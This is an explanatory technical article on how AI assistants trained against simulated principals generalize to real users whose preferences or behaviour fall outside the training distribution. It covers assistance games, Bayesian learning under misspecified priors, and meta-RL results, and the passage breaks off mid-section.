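# How agents trained on simulated principals behave with real people outside the training distribution

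## What are simulated principals, and when is a person outside their distribution?

A simulated principal is a computer program that stands in for a person while an AI agent is trained. "Principal" here means whoever the agent should serve, real or simulated. Developers choose a range of preferences that people might have, give each simulated principal its own preferences from that range, and train the agent over thousands or millions of encounters. The agent can't see these preferences, so it has to infer them from what the principal does, and training rewards it for helping. After training, the agent serves real people instead.

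Some real people will want something that no simulated principal wanted, and others will want something ordinary but show it in a way that no simulated principal did. Researchers in several fields have studied what trained agents do in such cases, though mostly under different names and with different stand-ins for the person.

### Why developers train on simulated people

Training an agent with real people is slow, and it can hurt them in the early stages, when the agent acts more or less at random. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) considers it infeasible for robots to learn from scratch in the real world how to help people with motor impairments bathe, dress or scratch an itch. Real-world testing is slow even when the robot works alone. In *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues, 2021),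 testing a single policy (a rule for choosing actions) for lifting a small cube took 60 to 75 minutes on a real robot arm, and such projects can produce hundreds of policies.

Simulated principals can play far more training games than people can. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained an assistant on four million rounds of a small fruit-collecting game, with 100 games for each of 40,000 updates to its network. Ten volunteers later played 20 games each with the finished assistants, which is about as many as researchers can ask of people in a laboratory.

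The same considerations apply to chat assistants. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that simulated users are cheap, scale easily and spare real people from talking to a half-trained model. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) lists training assistants over whole conversations as a key use of such simulators.

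### One training episode

The fruit game is the simplest example of the procedure. A program scatters ten pieces of fruit, lemons and plums, over a five-by-five grid, then picks which of the two fruits the principal wants. This preference is called $\theta$ (theta). The program reveals $\theta$ to the principal but hides it from the assistant.

At each of ten steps, each player moves one cell or stays put. If $\theta$ is "lemons", the principal heads for lemons, and the assistant can see where it goes. A player who enters a cell with fruit removes the fruit, and both players earn +1 if it was the right kind and −1 if not. The assistant does not see these rewards during the game, because they would reveal $\theta$. When the game ends, the training algorithm uses them to adjust the assistant's network toward choices that earn more. The program then draws a new $\theta$ and starts another game.

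The human model is the rule that determines how the principal acts once it has its $\theta$. In the fruit game, it is a second neural network trained alongside the assistant. Other designers fix the human model beforehand. It can be a planner that pursues $\theta$ almost perfectly, a network that imitates recordings of real people, or a blend of the two. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a blend to train an assistant that helps build houses in the video game Minecraft. In conversation, the human model is a user simulator, a language model that receives a hidden intent (such as having a text rewritten concisely) and writes the human's messages.

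### The assistance game

The formal version of this episode comes from two papers. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that observes everything except the user's goal, which comes from a finite set, such as the dishes someone might cook or the folders someone might be trying to open. It treats the user as part of the environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) replaces the goal with a general parameter of the reward and makes the human a full player, so she can give up some reward now to teach the agent what she wants. The result is a two-player game with a shared reward that depends on preferences only the human knows. Many researchers now call it an assistance game.

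Its parts are these:

- $S$, the set of states the world can be in. In the fruit game a state records where the fruit lies and where both players stand.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$, the actions open to the human and to the agent (R for robot).
- $\Theta$, the set of possible preferences, and $p(\theta)$, the prior, which gives the probability that a principal has preferences $\theta$. Strictly, the game draws $\theta$ and the first state together, from $p(s_1, \theta)$.
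- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the reward that both players receive.
- A transition rule $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t)$, which says how the world changes, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The human policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ gives the probability of each human action in state $s$ for someone with preferences $\theta$. This is the human model again, in symbols. The agent's policy cannot depend on $\theta$, so it depends on everything that has happened so far: $\pi_R(a^R_t \mid h_t)$, where $h_t = (s_1, a^H_1, a^R_1, \ldots, s_t)$ is the history up to step $t$. Over $T$ steps the two policies together earn the expected shared return

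$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that both players receive at step $t$, given the principal's $\theta$.

An agent policy that maximizes $J$ for a given $\pi_H$ is a best response to that $\pi_H$. Once the designers fix $\pi_H$, the simulated person is in effect part of an environment with one hidden variable, and training becomes a search for good behaviour in that environment.

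The expectation in $J$ averages over preferences from $p(\theta)$ and actions from $\pi_H$. So the training distribution has two parts, what simulated people want and how they act on it, and the designers choose both. Fern and colleagues kept these separate and warned that a developer may lack accurate information about either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the human policy also determines how much the agent should learn from each action. If the principal steps left, toward a lemon, how strongly this suggests that they want lemons depends on how often people who want lemons step left there, compared with people who want plums.

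### Support, and four kinds of unusual person

The support of a training distribution is the set of principals to which it gives positive probability. A person is off-support if the distribution gives no probability to their preferences or behaviour. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to tasks, defining a task $M$ as out of distribution when $p_{\text{train}}(M) = 0$ but $p_{\text{test}}(M) > 0$.

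This works for a list of distinct preferences, but it must be loosened for a continuous scale, where every exact value has probability zero. Leibovich and colleagues, who study simulated surroundings rather than simulated people, provide a usable version, in which the real case is within the distribution if training gave positive probability to a region around it where no policy's performance changes much.

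An imaginary assistant controls the heating in a flat, where $\theta$ is the evening temperature the occupant likes. The designers simulate people whose preferred temperature is a whole number of degrees from 17 to 24. Most like 20 or 21, and one in a thousand likes 24. Each simulated person sets the dial to their preferred temperature, and the assistant learns to warm the room in advance.

A real occupant who likes 24 degrees is rare but inside the support of the training distribution. The agent occasionally encountered simulated occupants like her, but because $J$ weights each kind of person by probability, serving them badly would have barely changed $J$.

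Someone who likes 20.5 degrees falls in a gap between simulated people, so he is off-support under the strict definition. Under the version with slack, he is on-support if half a degree makes no practical difference. Gaps matter more when preferences have many parts. In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, $\theta$ is a complete house, and there are on the order of $10^{400}$ possible houses. A training set can hold only a tiny fraction of them, so practically any house that a new person has in mind lies in a gap.

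An occupant who likes 14 degrees is beyond the training range, which stops at 17. The designers could have included her, since 14 is a valid value of $\theta$. Cases beyond the range can be hard to distinguish from wide gaps within it. In one of their simulations, He and colleagues gave each simulated person a hidden target on a circle. They drew 36 people for training from three quarters of the circle and kept the remaining quarter for the test. That quarter is outside the range of training angles, but it also resembles a gap because there are training angles on both sides of it.

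The last occupant cares little about temperature and a lot about the boiler's noise at night. $\Theta$ has no feature for noise, so it would not include her preferences however far the designers widened its temperature range.

An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrates the same distinction. A robot makes office supplies for a person who values $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples at $\theta p + (1-\theta) q$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. Someone who dislikes staples would need a $\theta$ above 1. At $\theta = 1.2$, each staple is worth −0.2 to her, so the formula still describes her even though her $\theta$ is outside the range. No value of $\theta$ describes someone who cares whether the paperclips are steel or plastic, because the formula includes only the quantities of paperclips and staples.

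A robot can still serve an off-support person well. The robot in this example can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. The best choice for the person at $\theta = 1.2$ is 90 paperclips, and a robot that mistook her for someone at $\theta = 1$ would also make 90 paperclips.

### Preference shift and behaviour shift

If any of the four occupants differs from the simulated people, the difference is only in what they want. A preference shift happens when a person wants something that no simulated principal wanted. A behaviour shift happens when a person wants something that a simulated principal also wanted, but acts or speaks in a way that no simulated principal did.

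Suppose an occupant likes 21 degrees, the most common preference, but turns the dial to 30 whenever she is cold because she believes the room will warm up faster. Her $\theta$ is well inside the support, but her way of expressing it is outside, because every simulated person set the dial to the temperature they liked. Behaviour shift can also occur when people don't yet know what they want. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that most methods for learning preferences from choices assume the choices are nearly optimal, and that these methods can fail when people are still finding out what they like. An occupant who tries 18 degrees one evening and 23 the next may still be finding out which temperature she likes.

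Designers often build some randomness into the human model, so that better actions are more likely but every action is possible. A behaviour shift therefore shows up only as a pattern of actions. A person might turn the dial to 30 once by mistake, but doing so every cold evening is a habit to which the human model gives almost no probability.

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) uses one set of hidden parameters for what a person values and another for the person's biases. Each set has its own prior, so a designer can widen either prior without changing the other. But the same action can be explained by values or by biases. An occupant who sets a thermostat to 30 degrees may want 30, or may want 21 and misunderstand how thermostats work.

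This distinction matters for reading experiments, because many of them tell participants what to want. In the study by Woodward and colleagues, volunteers collected lemons or plums as instructed, and those were the only two preferences in training. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, each participant built one assigned house several times. This design is useful because researchers who know $\theta$ can measure exactly how much the agent helped. But the volunteers bring only their own way of playing, not their own wishes. A bigger window counts as a mistake even if the participant would have preferred one. A study with assigned goals therefore tests mainly for behaviour shift, and tests for preference shift only as far as the researchers assign goals that training left out. Laidlaw and colleagues did so to a degree, since their participants built houses absent from training. But these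 houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so they test gaps in the training data more than goals further outside it.

### Four research traditions

Much of the relevant evidence comes from work that doesn't use the word "principal". The four most important lines of research differ in what is unknown to the agent.

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new one within a short interaction. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot chef that practises in many kitchens so that it can find its way around an unfamiliar one. The task, especially its hidden reward function, takes the place of the principal, and the agent usually learns about the task from the rewards it receives rather than by watching anyone.

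Domain randomization trains an agent in simulators whose settings, such as lighting, textures or friction, vary at random. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) describes the hope that the real world will look like "just another variation". The real world's unknown settings correspond to the principal, and the method assumes that they lie in the support of the training distribution, a hypothesis that Leibovich and colleagues state formally.

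Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with unfamiliar teammates without prior agreement on how to coordinate. The teammate corresponds to the principal. According to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022), a common approach is to give the agent a list of teammate types and assume that every new teammate behaves like one of them.

In zero-shot coordination, an agent must cooperate well with a new partner from their first encounter, without further training. The partner corresponds to the principal, but both sides know the goal, and the agent doesn't know how the partner will pursue it.

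Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this last problem with two strangers who each choose one of ten identical levers and earn a point only if they choose the same one. Each knows what the other wants, so evidence from zero-shot coordination bears almost entirely on behaviour shift. Meta-RL comes closer to preference shift because its rewards are hidden. Ad hoc teamwork can involve both, because teammates may have their own aims besides the shared one. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) studies that problem in language models that have to work together without an agreed protocol.

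Human partners also fit the strict form of zero-shot coordination poorly. Hu and colleagues assume that the new partner is an agent whose designers prepared it to play with strangers. A person playing the same game has usually had no such preparation.

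## What would an ideal learner do with a person its training ruled out?

A Bayes-optimal agent provides a baseline for both kinds of shift. It starts with a prior over principals, updates it by Bayes' rule as it observes the principal, and picks the action with the highest expected reward, including later reward from what the action may teach it. Training on many simulated principals pushes an agent with memory towards this ideal, with the designers' distribution $p(\theta)$ as the prior. Real networks only approximate the ideal, least reliably outside their training range, but it shows which failures would remain even if training worked perfectly.

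### Why training over sampled principals leads to Bayes' rule

Suppose an assistant makes offers and a principal approves or refuses each one. The training distribution contains two types of principal, A and B, in equal numbers. Type A approves option x 80% of the time, and type B approves it 20% of the time.

Suppose training runs 1,000 episodes that all open with an offer of x. About 400 of the 500 type A principals approve it, and so do about 100 of the 500 type B principals. So 80% of the episodes that open with an approval have a type A principal. The assistant can't see the principal's type, but the type affects later answers. In the episodes that open with an approval, a second offer of x succeeds $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of the time. A network that learns to predict the second answer does best on average if it outputs 68%, which is also the probability Bayes' rule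 gives.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, derive the general version. If a program draws a hidden $\theta$ and then generates observations $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ from it, a learner that sees only the past observations $x_{<t}$ faces a next observation with probability

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{\theta} P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})\, P(\theta \mid x_{<t}),$$

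which is the Bayesian prediction. Sampling has already filtered the data through Bayes' rule, so a network that fits the data well enough behaves as if it were applying the rule. After training, its weights stay fixed and its memory does the updating. For a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand, the memory needs only two counts: after $n$ tosses with $n_H$ heads, the correct probability of another head is $(n_H + 1)/(n + 2)$.

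Choosing actions works in much the same way. The expected return $J$ averages over $p(\theta)$, so the policy with the highest $J$ is the Bayes-optimal agent for that prior. Ortega and colleagues assume throughout that the truth is one of the hypotheses the learner trained on, which is false for an off-support person.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the link on problems simple enough to have known Bayesian solutions. In ten tasks, a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) predicted the next observation, such as a coin toss. In four others, called bandit tasks, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted 20 steps and began with hidden parameters newly drawn from a fixed prior. The researchers trained ten networks per task and compared them with the exact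 Bayes-optimal agent over 500 episodes. The networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agent's, and networks with different random starting weights converged on the same behaviour.

The trained networks' memory states also matched the Bayesian agent's, though not perfectly. Mikulik and colleagues could translate a network's states into the Bayesian agent's and recover nearly the same outputs. Translating in the other direction sometimes failed, which they attribute to networks storing more information than they need. For example, a network may distinguish heads-tails-heads from tails-heads-heads, although only the numbers of heads and tails matter.

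This is good evidence for the link between training and Bayes' rule, but only for small tasks and the distributions the networks trained on. In one of the bandit tasks, the prior covered every possible payout probability, so no slot machine could have fallen outside it.

### A zero prior stays at zero

After a history $h$, Bayes' rule gives the probability of preferences $\theta$ as

$$p(\theta \mid h) = \frac{p(h \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(h \mid \theta')\, p(\theta')}.$$

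If $p(\theta) = 0$, the numerator is zero for every history, so a person can demonstrate an excluded preference any number of times without raising its probability. Her behaviour only shifts probability among the types that the prior includes.

Sometimes none of the simulated types could have behaved as the real person did. The denominator in Bayes' rule is then also zero, so the posterior (the updated belief) is undefined. In the heated flat, no simulated occupant ever set the dial below 17, so a real occupant's setting of 14 has probability zero under every hypothesis.

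A list of types can fail like this even when it covers everything a person does. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes an agent with a list of possible teammate types, one that always plays action A and one that always plays B. Its teammate switches at random between the two. The agent assumes that a teammate keeps one type throughout, so it rules out both types once it has seen both actions. A person whose wishes vary with her mood could have the same effect on an assistant that models each mood as a separate type.

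*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) adopts the convention that when the prior rules out what has happened, the posterior can be any distribution, and suggests the original prior as a default. So two agents can both count as Bayesian and still treat a person their training ruled out in completely different ways.

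Economists who study wrong models usually assume that this case doesn't occur. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, require at least one hypothesis to give positive probability to everything that can really happen. Designers often build randomness into the human model, which has the same effect. The posterior then always exists, but the agent can become confident that the person is someone else.

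### Which type the agent settles on

A learner is misspecified if the truth is not among its hypotheses. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions a misspecified learner's belief still narrows to a particular set of hypotheses. That set may contain more than one hypothesis, and the belief need not converge within it.

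The hypotheses in this set are the ones closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. If $P(o)$ is the true probability that the person does $o$, and $Q(o)$ is the probability under some type, the divergence is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{o} P(o) \ln \frac{P(o)}{Q(o)}.$$

The divergence of a type from a person is zero if the type predicts her perfectly, and infinite if the type gives zero probability to something she sometimes does. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* gives a modern statement of the result, which is that the posterior concentrates near the points in the prior's support that minimize this divergence. The result needs no extra conditions for a short list of types, but it does for very rich sets of hypotheses, and *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) gives two examples of why.

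Bayes' rule leads to this particular measure because it multiplies probabilities. Each observation $o$ adds $\ln(Q_A(o)/Q_B(o))$ to the log-odds of type A against type B. If the observations really come from $P$, the average addition is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q_B) - D(P \,\|\, Q_A).$$

The log-odds therefore grow in proportion to the number of observations, in favour of the type with the smaller divergence. Belief in the other type shrinks exponentially, even when both types are far from the truth.

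Suppose the simulated occupants of the flat now miss their preferred temperature slightly, so that their dial settings follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of one degree. If a real person's settings have the same spread, her divergence from each type is half the squared distance between their average settings. For an occupant who likes 14 degrees, the divergence is 4.5 from the 17-degree type and 8 from the 18-degree type. The agent soon becomes almost certain that she likes 17, which is wrong but is the closest temperature on its list.

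The woman who likes 21 degrees but turns the dial to 30 fares worse in one respect, because the agent practically rules out her true preference within a few cold evenings even though it is on the agent's list. Her dial settings are nearest to those of the 24-degree type, with a divergence of 18, compared with 40.5 for the 21-degree type. The divergence compares people by their behaviour, so the nearest type need not have the nearest preferences.

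### A person who likes the option that nobody liked

In that example the agent at least sees the unusual behaviour. It may not even get that far if its own choices determine what it sees. Suppose the assistant can offer x, y or z and earns one point for each approval. These are the probabilities that each principal approves an offer:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
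| Type B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Real person | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The prior gives A and B equal probability. An approval of x multiplies the odds on A by $0.8/0.2 = 4$, and a refusal divides them by 4. Because the real person approves x six times in ten, each offer raises the log-odds by $(0.6 - 0.4)\ln 4 \approx 0.277$ on average. After 20 offers, the expected log-odds are about 5.5, the same as after 12 approvals and 8 refusals. This corresponds to odds of 256 to 1, or a 99.6% probability of type A.

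Early refusals may make the agent switch to y for a while. But she refuses y seven times in ten, and each refusal of y also multiplies the odds on A by 4. The agent's belief therefore drifts towards A whichever offer it makes.

The agent never offers z. Types A and B both approve it only 20% of the time, while the better of x and y always has an expected approval rate of at least 50%. Offering z also wouldn't help the agent tell whether she is A or B, because both approve it equally often. So the agent keeps offering x and gets about 12 approvals in 20 offers, when z would have gotten 18.

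Forcing the agent to try z would not help. Suppose the designers made it offer z 20 times, and she approved 18 of those offers. Each answer is equally probable under A and B, so the odds between them would not change. The agent would still expect a 20% approval rate for the next offer of z, and it would go back to x.

A human assistant would probably notice long before then that something was wrong. A Bayes-optimal agent has no "none of the above" hypothesis unless its designers include one. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, describe such agents as ambiguity-neutral, meaning that they act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew all the relevant probabilities. An ambiguity-sensitive agent would act differently once it recognized that it lacked knowledge, but the Bayes-optimal agent here keeps choosing the best offer for type A.

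### When belief never settles

A different failure occurs if we make one small change to the real person, so that she approves x with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6.

Whichever type the agent favours, acting on that belief produces evidence against it. While the agent favours type A, it offers x, which the person refuses more often than she approves, so its belief moves towards B. Once it favours B, it offers y, which she refuses 70% of the time, so its belief moves back towards A.

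These swings are large. If the agent breaks ties with a coin toss, it spends nearly half its time at least 94% sure of one of the two types. In the long run it offers x two thirds of the time and y one third, because at that ratio its average shifts in belief towards A and towards B cancel out. She approves about 37% of these offers and would have approved 90% of offers of z. To her, the assistant seems indecisive, although her wishes haven't changed.

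Nyarko's *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (1991) is the classic source for this behaviour. Esponda and Pouzo describe a version in which a seller chooses between a price of 2 and a price of 10. Customers buy 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns more. The seller assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, but the range of lines he considers excludes the true one. If he always charges 2, the line that best fits his sales predicts 10 sales at the high price. That would bring in 100 instead of 68, so he raises the price. If he always charges 10, every line that fits his sales predicts at least 26 sales at the low price, so he lowers the price again.

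To describe where such a learner can end up, Esponda and Pouzo define a Berk-Nash equilibrium. It has two conditions. Every action the agent takes must be optimal given its belief, and the belief may include only hypotheses that minimize

$$K(\sigma, \theta) = \sum_{a} \sigma(a)\, D(P_a \,\|\, Q_{\theta,a}),$$

where $\sigma(a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$, $P_a$ is the true distribution of what follows, and $Q_{\theta,a}$ is the distribution that hypothesis $\theta$ predicts. The nearest hypothesis therefore depends on what the agent does. Actions it never takes have a weight of zero, so no evidence ever corrects its beliefs about them. The assistant's belief about z is such a case.

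In the seller's only equilibrium, he charges a price of 2 in 35 out of every 36 periods. In the assistant's only equilibrium, it chooses x two thirds of the time and y one third of the time. At those frequencies, A and B are equally close to the real person, and an assistant that considers A and B equally likely has no preference between x and y.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a misspecified learner's behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium, but not that it always converges. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, show that in some of Nyarko's examples the agent never settles on one action, but the fraction of time it spends on each action converges in the long run. They also give examples in which even these fractions keep changing. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove that beliefs and actions do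 converge in a class of problems with continuous states and actions, where a single number can summarize the agent's beliefs. So a misspecified assistant may settle into stable behaviour, but that doesn't show that it has understood the person.

### How much a wrong prior can cost

Simchowitz and colleagues derive an upper limit on the damage. Their simplest result concerns Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current belief before each action, then acts as if it were true. In the three-option example, the agent would draw A or B and offer x or y accordingly, so it would never offer z either. Thompson sampling is relevant to trained assistants because, as Ortega and colleagues explain, an agent that learns to imitate experts who can see $\theta$ becomes a Thompson sampler.

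Let $P$ be the distribution of real people and $P'$ the prior that the agent uses. Compare this agent with one that uses $P$ as its prior, when both serve people from $P$ for $H$ steps. Their expected total rewards differ by at most

$$2H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P, P') \cdot B.$$

$B$ is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst options for any one person. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $P'$ assign to the same event. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no people in common.

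At each step, the wrong prior changes the agent's choice with an average probability of at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}$. Over $H$ steps, the probability that the two agents ever choose differently is therefore at most $2H \cdot \mathrm{TV}$. If they do, the agent loses at most $B$ per step, or $BH$ in total. Multiplying this loss by the probability gives the bound.

With 20 offers and $B = 1$, the bound is $800 \times \mathrm{TV}$ approvals. At most 20 approvals can be lost, so the bound gives no useful guarantee once TV reaches 1/40, or 2.5%. If the real people are all off-support, TV is 1 and the bound, though still valid, is 800 approvals.

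This upper bound cannot be tightened much in general. Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which Thompson sampling loses about $\tfrac{1}{2}H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV}$, which is within a factor of four of the bound. Their construction requires many steps, far more options than steps, and a very small TV.

A fully Bayes-optimal agent has a better guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, switching from $P'$ to $P$ changes the expected total reward of any fixed policy by at most $H \cdot \mathrm{TV}$. Applying this bound to both the best policy for $P$ and the best policy for $P'$ limits the loss to $2H \cdot \mathrm{TV}$. At a TV of 1, that limit is 40 approvals, still more than the 20 available.

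Both guarantees apply to averages over a population. If 1% of real people want z and the prior describes everyone else correctly, TV is about 0.01, and a Bayes-optimal agent loses at most 0.4 approvals per person on average. The loss can fall entirely on that 1%. If each of them loses six approvals, as in the example, the average loss across the population is only 0.06.

### A grain of truth, and how long it takes to grow

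A seemingly easy remedy is to give every conceivable preference a little probability. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives the real person's type some positive probability, however small. Albrecht and colleagues extend a theorem from game theory to show that if a teammate keeps one type throughout and the agent's prior contains a grain of truth, the agent's predictions of what will happen eventually become arbitrarily accurate.

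Even a learner that gives the real person's type some prior probability can take a long time to act on it. The three-option example could include a type C that approves exactly as the real person does (0.6, 0.3 and 0.9), with a prior probability of one in a thousand. Each answer to an offer of x raises the log-odds of C against A by only about 0.105 on average, because the two types respond to x in similar ways. An agent that considers only its next offer will not try z until C is about twice as probable as A, which takes around 66 offers of x. After 20 offers, the probability of C is still less than 2%.

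An agent that plans ahead would try z sooner, since one approval of z multiplies the odds on C by 4.5. But it can gain less from this information when fewer offers remain. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a news site that has only a few chances to recommend an article before a new reader leaves. They consider the grain-of-truth argument uninformative for interactions this short.

Even with unlimited time, an agent may not serve the person well. Suppose C matched A exactly on x and y and differed only in its liking for z. Offers of x would then not show whether the person was A or C. An agent that considered only the next offer would settle on x and never find out, although its predictions about x would be perfect. The theorem covers only predictions of what will happen, not how the person would have answered an offer the agent never made.

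The prior can also have lasting effects if the other player adapts. Albrecht and colleagues tested a type-based agent in 78 simple two-player games, comparing ten ways of setting its prior over ten types, which included the correct one. The agent often identified the correct type within three to five rounds. Different priors still led to significantly different long-run payoffs, because they changed the agent's first moves and the other player reacted to those moves. People also adapt to an assistant's early behaviour, so the effects of a poor start may persist after the assistant corrects the mistaken belief that caused it.

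### When the wrong type does no harm

An agent can be wrong about a person and still do the right thing, as with the woman who disliked staples and got her 90 paperclips. Its action is right exactly when the nearest type in its training calls for the same action as the person's real preferences.

Another person in the three-option example, also off-support, approves x, y and z with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The agent becomes sure that she is type A and offers x, her favourite. It overestimates how often she will approve, but no other policy would serve her better. The person who loves z approves x and y with the same probabilities as she does. Because the agent never offers z, nothing it observes can distinguish the two, even though offering x to the person who loves z earns a third fewer approvals than offering z would.

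Albrecht and colleagues study the same question for tasks that two players must complete together. In one example, the agent must choose the same direction as its teammate once, and the teammate alternates between left and right, starting with left. The agent's list has two types of teammate, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each type predicts the teammate's moves correctly only about half of the time, but both correctly predict "right" on the second move, so the agent completes the task by then. If the list has only a type that alternates starting with right, the agent chooses the wrong direction every time and never completes the task, though it expects to succeed at every step.

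They call a list like the second one critical. It can trap the agent in a loop where it believes its actions can finish the task but different actions are needed. For lists that are not critical, they prove several guarantees by comparing the agent with an ideal one that knows the teammate's true type. If the agent only chooses actions that the ideal agent might also have chosen, and neither discounts later success, it completes the task with the same probability as the ideal agent. These guarantees do not require the agent's predictions to be accurate. To escape a critical list, they suggest adding a method that learns the teammate's behaviour from scratch. As that method's predictions improve, the agent's belief shifts towards it and away from the fixed types.

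Those guarantees fit behaviour shift better than preference shift. The agents in these proofs know what counts as success and are unsure only about how the teammate will act, so learning the teammate's behaviour from scratch is enough to correct them. An assistant that faces a preference shift is also wrong about the goal. It would still offer x to the woman who wants z, even with a better model of how she responds to x and y.

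## What do trained networks do beyond their training range, and does widening it help?

In the three-option example, the Bayes-optimal agent never offers z, however long it serves a person who loves z. A trained network need not fail in the same way, because training pushes it towards the Bayes-optimal agent only on histories that occur in training. On any other history, its output depends on how it generalizes, and may serve the person better than the Bayes-optimal agent would, or much worse.

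### What training leaves open

Suppose three networks have trained to heat the flat for occupants who like 17 to 24 degrees. All three heat the room correctly at every dial setting in that range. Then a new occupant sets the dial to 14.

The first network has in effect learned to heat to whatever temperature the dial shows, so it heats to 14. The second has learned to pick one of eight temperatures and picks 17, as the Bayes-optimal agent would. The third has weights that happen to produce 19. All three earned the same return in training, so the training objective doesn't favor the first over the third. Which one the developers get depends on the network's design and the details of the training algorithm.

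Gaps within the training range are usually easier for a network than values beyond it. If the simulated occupants included some who like 20 degrees and some who like 21, a network whose output changes smoothly will heat to something in between for an occupant who likes 20.5. A Bayes-optimal agent that considers only whole degrees would have to settle on 20 or 21.

But an off-support person can produce a familiar history. The person who loves z typically approves about 12 of 20 offers of x. Type A principals give exactly 12 approvals in 20 offers about 2% of the time, so a network trained on millions of episodes has trained on many such histories. It has learned to keep offering x, and the better its training went, the more closely it reproduces the Bayesian mistake. A network can only do better if the person does something that simulated people rarely or never did.

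### VariBAD and its two weak points

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) presents an agent that approximates Bayes-optimal behaviour using separate networks for belief and action. This separation makes it easier to see where the approximation can fail.

A recurrent encoder network uses the states, actions and rewards so far to produce a belief about the current task. The belief consists of a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of a short vector $m$. A policy network then chooses an action based on the current state and this belief, including its uncertainty.

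Nobody tells the encoder what $m$ should mean. During training, a third network, the decoder, has to predict the rewards and states of the whole episode from $m$, including steps that haven't happened yet. If $\tau_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $\tau_H$ the whole episode and $q(m \mid \tau_t)$ the belief, the encoder and decoder learn to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(m \mid \tau_t)}\left[\log p(\tau_H \mid m)\right] - D\big(q(m \mid \tau_t) \,\|\, q(m \mid \tau_{t-1})\big).$$

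The first term is higher when the predictions are better. The second penalizes changing the belief from one step to the next, so a change is worthwhile only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. After training, all weights stay fixed and the agent no longer uses the decoder.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested VariBAD on a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal. The agent earned +1 for each step on the goal and −0.1 for each step elsewhere, and returned to the start after 15 steps. VariBAD searched the possible cells systematically, and from the third round it did as well as an agent that knew where the goal was. The exact Bayes-optimal agent reached that level in the second round, and an agent using Thompson sampling needed six rounds.

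The goals in this test came from the training distribution. Zintgraf and colleagues predict that the encoder's belief will be wrong for tasks outside that distribution, because the encoder learned both its prior and how to update it on other tasks. They also predict that the policy will not be able to interpret a belief that it never received in training. In the flat, the encoder might correctly infer that an occupant prefers a temperature below 17 degrees, but the policy might still heat to 19 because it was never trained on such a belief.

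### Goals that training left out

Lee and Chung (2021), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture*, tested this on a seven-by-seven grid. The hidden goal was always in one of 18 cells during training and in one of the 27 others during the test. The test cells lay between an inner and an outer group of training cells. The agent had four rounds of 30 steps to find each goal and exploit it, and two rounds were enough to visit every cell.

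Once a Bayesian agent with the training prior has found all 18 training cells empty, Bayes' rule no longer determines what it should do.

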